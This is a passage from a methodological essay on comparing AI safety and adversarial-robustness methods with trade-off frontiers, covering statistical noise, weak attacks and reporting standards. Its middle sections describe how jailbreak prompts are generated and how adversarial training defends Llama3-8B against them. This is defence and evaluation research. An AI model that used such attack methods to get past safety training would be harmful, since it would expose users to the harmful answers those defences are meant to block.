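Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, object to ranking language models by one score because users want different things from them. They compare a model's *utility* to users (economists' term for the benefit someone gets from a product) with the utility implied by its leaderboard rank. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, and also from speed, low running costs and robustness. On a typical leaderboard, a gain in accuracy counts only if it moves the model up a place, and robustness doesn't count.

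Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81%, while a large one scores 92%. A small model with 85% accuracy might suit many users best, but its developers would get little credit on the leaderboard, so few people would build one. They also expect researchers who submit papers to value accuracy more than other users do, since a reviewer may reject a model that isn't state of the art.

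One proposal is for leaderboards to require figures such as model size, energy use and response time, and let visitors set their own weights. To estimate the weights for a group of users, researchers could ask its members how much they would pay to cut the response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

A frontier is useful even when nobody knows how much weight to give each measure, because anyone who wants more of both can find their best choice on it. Among the eleven methods that Wang and Liu compared, MMA makes the fewest mistakes overall if attackers alter less than 10% of the images, KD+SWA does between 10% and 55%, and RPAT++ does above 55%. WA never makes the fewest, but it suits someone who wants the most robust method with at least 83% clean accuracy.

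The advice for rare attacks changes if the plot includes an undefended network with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. That network makes the fewest mistakes when attackers alter less than about 18% of the images, and MMA is then never the best choice, whatever share of the images they alter.

Rankings of language models also depend on priorities. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of safety, security and privacy, gives GPT-5 the highest overall score, 81.8, with three other models less than two points behind. No model leads on every dimension, and changing the priorities moved models by up to 13 places.

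### Comparing methods at the same cost

A higher safety score may mean that a method achieves safety with less loss of performance, or only that its developers chose a more cautious setting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found only the second. Some training configurations produced safer agents than others, but those agents were proportionally less helpful. Differences in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Even training for both goals at once produced another point on the same line. Someone who saw only the safety scores could have mistaken a move along this line for a better method.

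*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) presents a frontier on which a new method, DAT, does seem to provide more safety for the same loss. DAT is meant to make Llama3-8B resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers. It uses a second language model to write varied prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer, then trains Llama to refuse them, even after a worst-case change to the numbers that represent their words. Another term in the objective keeps Llama's behaviour in ordinary conversations close to what it was before.

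To trace the curve, Hu and colleagues varied the weight of that last term and the number of attack steps in training. They measured how often the model withstood inpainting, a jailbreak that also uses prompts from a second model. They also measured how often it complied with requests from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods at all their settings. When they tuned DAT to comply almost as often as the original model, it was still as robust as the earlier methods.

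The next table shows results for each method's main setting on 100 kinds of harmful request. In the last column, a request counts as withstood only if all five attacks failed.

| Version of Llama3-8B | Harmless requests answered (%) | Inpainting withstood (%) | All five attacks withstood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 2 | 0 |
| CAT | 46.4 | 12 | 12 |
| MixAT-GCG | 45.6 | 23 | 23 |
| DAT without worst-case changes | 53.6 | 77 | 12 |
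| DAT | 46.4 | 68 | 64 |

CAT, an earlier method, happens to answer the same share of harmless requests as DAT, but DAT withstands all the attacks on 64% of harmful requests, compared with 12% for CAT. Hu and colleagues also compared two sets of training prompts, after adjusting the models to equal compliance. The model withstood 78% of inpainting attacks after training on the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers, and 39% after training on the least likely ones. Without the adjustment, part of that difference might have come from one model refusing more requests.

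The comparison depends heavily on which attack the plot uses. The version without worst-case changes dominates DAT at its main setting when the plot shows compliance and resistance to inpainting. But an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt broke that version on 88% of requests.

Hu and colleagues didn't draw a trade-off curve for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On that model, DAT withstood every attack on 82% of harmful requests and CAT on 7%, but DAT answered fewer harmless requests (46.4%, against 54.4% for CAT). Neither method is better on both measures, and without a curve, a reader can't tell how robust DAT would be if it answered as many harmless requests as CAT.

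### Settings and losses that stay out of sight

A trade-off curve makes it hard for authors to hide unfavourable settings. If a defence works well only when clean accuracy is very low, the rest of the curve shows this. When authors report only one operating point, readers have to trust that it is typical.

A trade-off curve between two measures can still leave out a third. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested classifiers that abstain when they are unsure. Several kinds of adversarial training raised robust accuracy but made the classifiers' uncertainty worse at predicting their mistakes. Under attack, the classifiers were too confident in some of their wrong answers to abstain from them, and a table of robust accuracy would not show this problem.

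Sournac and colleagues plot robustness against the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but their robustness axis averages clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, so the plot hides the trade-off between those two.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, draw a frontier of robust accuracy against training time. They compare methods that aim to make adversarial training faster, usually by attacking each training image in one step instead of several. All 21 methods in their CIFAR-10 test used the same network, the same number of passes through the data and no extra images, so it is easier than on RobustBench to credit a gain to the training method. The table shows the five methods on their frontier and two others.

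| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time (minutes) | On the time frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5 | 48.6 | 30 | Yes |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.6 | 49.4 | 43 | Yes |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 43 | Yes |
| NU-AT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 49 | Yes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 | Yes |
| GAT | 85.1 | 49.2 | 48 | No |
| Plain PGD | 85.4 | 44.3 | 116 | No |

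LIET comes within half a point of the highest robust accuracy in little more than a third of the time. Plain PGD training is off the frontier of training time and robust accuracy because FGSM-RS-CS is both faster and more robust, but plain PGD has the highest clean accuracy of all 21 methods. GAT is also off the frontier, although it is almost five points more robust than plain PGD, trains more than twice as fast, and is nearly as accurate on clean images.

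On a plot of clean against robust accuracy, the frontier would be plain PGD, GAT and PGD with weight averaging. Only PGD with weight averaging is also on the frontier for training time. With all three measures, the frontier includes ten of the 21 methods, twice as many as Pan and Yao's frontier. Adding a third measure keeps useful methods such as GAT on the frontier, but it also gives readers more methods to choose from.

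### The case for one number

With a single score, anyone can plot the best robust accuracy each year to see whether it is rising, and a new research group knows what it has to beat. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that leaderboards have helped produce more accurate models, and that shared tests had been driving progress in language processing since at least the 1990s.

Frontiers also take more work to measure. Shan and colleagues study arenas, where people see two models' answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Their algorithm collects comparisons on one measure at a time, such as code or mathematics, and stops testing a model once there is enough evidence to tell whether it is on the frontier. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed still grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures. It also grows with the inverse square of the gaps between models, so halving the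 gaps roughly quadruples that number. On a public set of comparisons covering code, mathematics and following instructions, the algorithm found three models on the frontier, where a ranking by one score would have produced a single winner.

There are good reasons to publish a summary score, but they don't justify publishing it alone. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) argues for shared tests with numerical scores in science and engineering, but it recommends a profile of several scores for each method. A profile can show that one method copes well with noisy data and another with very little data. Anyone who wants a composite score can average the scores in the profile.

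A reader can calculate either mean from ReBAT's clean and robust accuracy, but can't recover those two scores from a mean of 66.4 alone. A leaderboard can also rank methods without averaging, for example by robust accuracy among those with at least 82% clean accuracy. In Wang and Liu's experiments, that rule puts RPAT++ first and excludes the version of ReBAT that lost 4.52 points of clean accuracy to gain 0.19 points of robust accuracy.

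## How can a frontier mislead, and what should a paper report?

Some of the robust accuracies in Wang and Liu's comparison differ by only two or three tenths of a percentage point. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ test images right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is the typical distance between that accuracy and the one it would have on an unlimited supply of similar images. At 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the 0.19 points that ReBAT gained from a stronger training attack could easily be luck.

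Testing two classifiers on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that, of $n$ images, only the first classifier is right on $b$ and only the second is right on $c$. Their accuracies differ by $(b-c)/n$, and if the classifiers are equally good, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. ReBAT's gain is 19 images. It would reach two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if there were no more than about 90 images that just one of the two versions got right. If there were 500, which is more plausible for networks trained differently, the standard error would be 22 images.

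A paired test accounts for luck in the choice of test images but not for luck in training, so authors also need to repeat training with different random seeds. Picking the best run makes the problem worse. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of ten runs will be almost half a point above the average. A frontier consists of the best results, so it tends to include lucky runs.

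A small test can be enough to show a large gap. With 100 harmful requests, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, too small to explain DAT's lead over CAT of 64% to 12%.

### Weak attacks and false frontiers

A weak attack overstates robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so it makes the whole curve look better than it should. It can also change the ranking of methods, because some defences gain far more than others. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight.

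The table compares Mądry's network with three later CIFAR-10 defences, by Wang and Zhang, Zhang and Xu, and Carmon and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as published | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

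On the published figures, each of the first two defences dominates both of the last two, but under AutoAttack neither dominates either of them. The published figures would have kept the defence by Carmon and colleagues off the frontier, yet it was the most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at the usual limit of 8.

The same 25 models show why a claim of robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy needs stronger testing. The seven with the highest clean accuracy all lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy in the retest, while 16 of the other 18 lost less than 6. There is no reason for a network to lose clean accuracy if it hasn't become robust, so under a weak evaluation a failed defence looks just like one that adds robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

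An attack can fail even when a network isn't robust. The PGD attack follows the gradient of the loss, but if a network's internal scores for the classes are very large, its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published defence that was 79.7% accurate under one gradient-based attack but only 40.2% under AutoAttack. Dividing all the network's scores by the same constant, which can't change its answers, made PGD work much better.

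A weak attack can also make a real trade-off look better than it is. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of adversarial training that stops attacking a training image soon after the attack succeeds. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points under 10-step PGD, but by 2.5 points under the stronger AutoAttack.

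Even AutoAttack is a fixed program, and a new defence may happen to block it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask authors to design attacks for their own defence. They also suggest ways to check that an attack is working. Its success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed to change the picture more, and reach 100% when there is no limit, since an attacker who can change every colour value by half the scale can turn any picture solid grey. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. An attack that ignores gradients shouldn't do better than one that uses them.

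A reviewer who suspects that a method was tested against a weak attack should ask for a stronger one before dismissing the method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents attacks on thirteen defences but cautions that the techniques behind those defences may still have merit.

### Results at one attack size

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at a limit of 8 are two points on a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the attacker's limit grows from zero. The curves of two defences can cross, so the defence that is more accurate at a limit of 8 may be less accurate at 12.

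*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at a range of limits on how much an attack could change an image. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the range. With the usual limit, which applies to the change in each colour value, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may be noise, because the tests used 1,000 images. With the usual limit, the researchers also saw only one pair of defences change order at limits above the standard size.

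The kind of limit made a bigger difference. One CIFAR-10 defence ranked first, averaged over all sizes of change, when the limit applied to individual colour values, but 16th of 20 when it applied to the overall change. A paper that claims general robustness needs to test several kinds of change, while a paper that claims protection against one kind needs to test only that kind.

### Unequal tuning and missing baselines

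Pang and colleagues compared the training settings of 21 adversarial training methods. The methods used between 30 and 300 passes through the data and three different values of *weight decay*, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. With plain PGD training, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 changed clean accuracy by 0.2 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points.

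The next table shows how this can affect a comparison. All three networks have the same design.

| Method | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.0005 | 87.4 | 51.9 |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 85.2 | 51.5 |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 85.5 | 53.8 |

A paper that tuned PGD training but left TRADES at its original weight decay of 0.0002 would report that PGD training dominates. With equal weight decay, TRADES is about two points more robust and two points less accurate on clean images, so neither method dominates.

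Language modelling has had the same problem. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, describes a series of gains that researchers had credited to new network designs. A later study traced the gains to better tuning and found that, with equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 outperformed the newer ones.

Authors can also favour their own method by testing it at more settings than its rivals. If a plot shows ten settings of the new method and one of each rival, the new method may fill most of the frontier even if the rivals would have matched it at other settings. Leaving out the range where the new method does badly also makes it look better.

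Simple baselines are easy to leave out. Pang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which stopping early did as well as almost all the published improvements to PGD training. In Wang and Liu's comparison, EWAT would have been on the frontier if they had left out WA and KD+SWA, the two methods that average weights.

An even simpler baseline is to choose at random which of two networks classifies each image. Suppose that 13% of images go to an undefended network with 95% clean accuracy and the rest go to KD+SWA. This mixture has 85.5% clean accuracy, the same as MMA, and at least 43% robust accuracy, compared with 37% for MMA. The robust accuracy figure for the mixture assumes one attack attempt per image, and an attacker who can keep trying will eventually reach the undefended network. Still, if a method can't beat random mixing, the paper needs to explain what the method adds.

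### How many methods reach the frontier by chance?

Suppose that 20 methods have random, independent rankings on two measures, with no ties. List them from best to worst on the first measure. The method in place $k$ is undominated only if its score on the second measure is the best of the first $k$ methods, which has a chance of $1/k$. The expected number of undominated methods is

$$H_{20}=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{1}{k}\approx 3.6.$$

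With a third measure, the method in place $k$ is undominated if no method above it is better on both remaining measures. In other words, it must be on the two-measure frontier of the first $k$ methods. That frontier has $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ members on average, and each of the $k$ methods is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance is $H_k/k$. The expected number is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{H_k}{k}=\frac12\Big(H_{20}^2+\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{1}{k^2}\Big)\approx 7.3.$$

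The same argument puts an average of about 11.0 methods on the frontier with four measures and 14.2 with five. A method ranked at random therefore has an 18% chance of reaching the frontier with two measures and a 71% chance with five. In Pan and Yao's comparison of 21 methods, five were on the frontier with two measures and ten with three, whereas random rankings would have put an average of 3.6 and 7.4 there.

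Correlation between the measures changes these numbers. With two measures, the number of undominated methods ranges from one, if both rank the methods identically, to all 20, if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack usually rise together, so using both measures instead of one enlarges the frontier only a little.

Clean and robust accuracy often trade off, which puts more methods on the frontier. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) analyses random points whose scores can't add up to more than a fixed total. In that setting, the number of undominated points among $n$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ for two measures and $n^{2/3}$ for three, much faster than for independent measures. With 20 methods and two measures, an average of about 7.0 methods are undominated, almost twice as many as with independent rankings.

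A place on the frontier is weak evidence that a method is good, especially if the authors chose the measures after seeing the results. Adding a measure can't remove a method from the frontier unless there are ties, so authors who keep adding measures will probably get their method onto it. Authors can avoid the suspicion that they did this by fixing the measures in advance and saying which users would choose their method over neighbouring methods on the frontier.

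### Averages over tasks and attacks

Plots for language models often measure capability by averaging over many benchmarks. If one task out of ten loses 30 points, as the router task did in Yuan's experiment, and the others don't change, the average falls by only 3 points. A paper should report the result for every task, or at least the worst result alongside the average.

Averaging over attacks causes a similar error. Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different 30. Its accuracy is 70% under either attack, but only 40% against someone who tries both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack on it.

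### What authors should report

A paper that proposes a safety method with a cost should include:

- Several operating points across the range that users might want, including settings where the method does badly.
- The untreated model, with the same design and data, tested in the same way. For a language model this means the version just before safety training, with wrong answers, refusals and abstentions counted separately.
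- The strongest rivals and a few simple baselines, with the same network, data and tuning effort. If later attacks have lowered a rival's robust accuracy, the paper should use the lower figure.
- The attacks and their settings, including at least one attack designed for this defence.
- The number of training runs, the spread between them, and a paired test for any small gap that matters to the argument.
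- The computation needed for tuning, training and each prediction.
- The intended use, with the likely frequency of attacks, the tasks that matter and the largest acceptable loss. As Carlini and colleagues point out, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and do little harm.

A reviewer should ask the authors about a missing item. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist blindly, because an ineffective defence could meet every recommendation, while Mądry's defence, one of the strongest of its time, did not meet them all. Lipton and Steinhardt likewise worry that overworked reviewers will fall back on checklists and reward formulaic papers. They don't want their standards to keep original ideas from being published.

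### When a full sweep is too expensive

Plain PGD training took Pan and Yao almost two hours per network on CIFAR-10. Training four methods at five settings, three times each, would take about 116 hours at that speed, and larger models need far more.

One well-chosen comparison is sometimes enough, without a full curve. If the new method at one setting beats a well-tuned competing method on both clean and robust accuracy by more than the noise, it has improved on that operating point. If each method wins on one measure, the authors can adjust one method until the two have equal robust accuracy, then compare clean accuracy. A second pair of results at a different level of robustness would show whether the advantage is limited to one part of the range. Repeating the training at one setting gives a rough idea of the noise at the others.

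Authors can also save computation on attacks, because adding attacks cannot raise a defence's measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which one defence, tested with a set of attacks that needs a third of the computation of the full set, already does worse at every attack size than a rival tested with the full set. Researchers could drop the weaker defence at that point. They would still need the full set to show that a method belongs on the frontier, and extra attacks for defences that hide their gradients, because all the attacks in the full set use gradients.

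Releasing the trained networks lets other researchers measure what a paper leaves out. According to Carlini and colleagues, a team that re-examined defences from ICLR 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

### Questions for reviewers

- At the same level of safety, which method is more accurate, and is the gap larger than the spread between runs?
- Did the rivals get the same data, network and tuning?
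- If the paper claims little or no loss, what did the authors do to break their own defence?
- Which settings, tasks or measures did they leave out?
- Would the method still be on the frontier without its most favourable measure, and does any user care about that measure?
- Would the paper have got a higher score if the authors had not reported the loss?

The last question applies a test from Lipton and Steinhardt, who propose that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose the full version of a paper reports five settings, one of which loses 12 points of clean accuracy for hardly any extra robustness, and a short version reports only the best setting. The full version includes everything in the short one, and users can ignore the bad setting. A reviewer who would score the short version higher is penalizing the authors for reporting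 the other four results.

The answer is less simple when extra results reveal a serious defect. Suppose the full version of a paper shows that weight averaging dominates the new method at every setting. The reviewer may be right to reject it, even though she would have accepted a version without that baseline. She would have been wrong to accept the shorter version without asking for the comparison. If she asks for it whenever it is missing, authors gain nothing by leaving it out.
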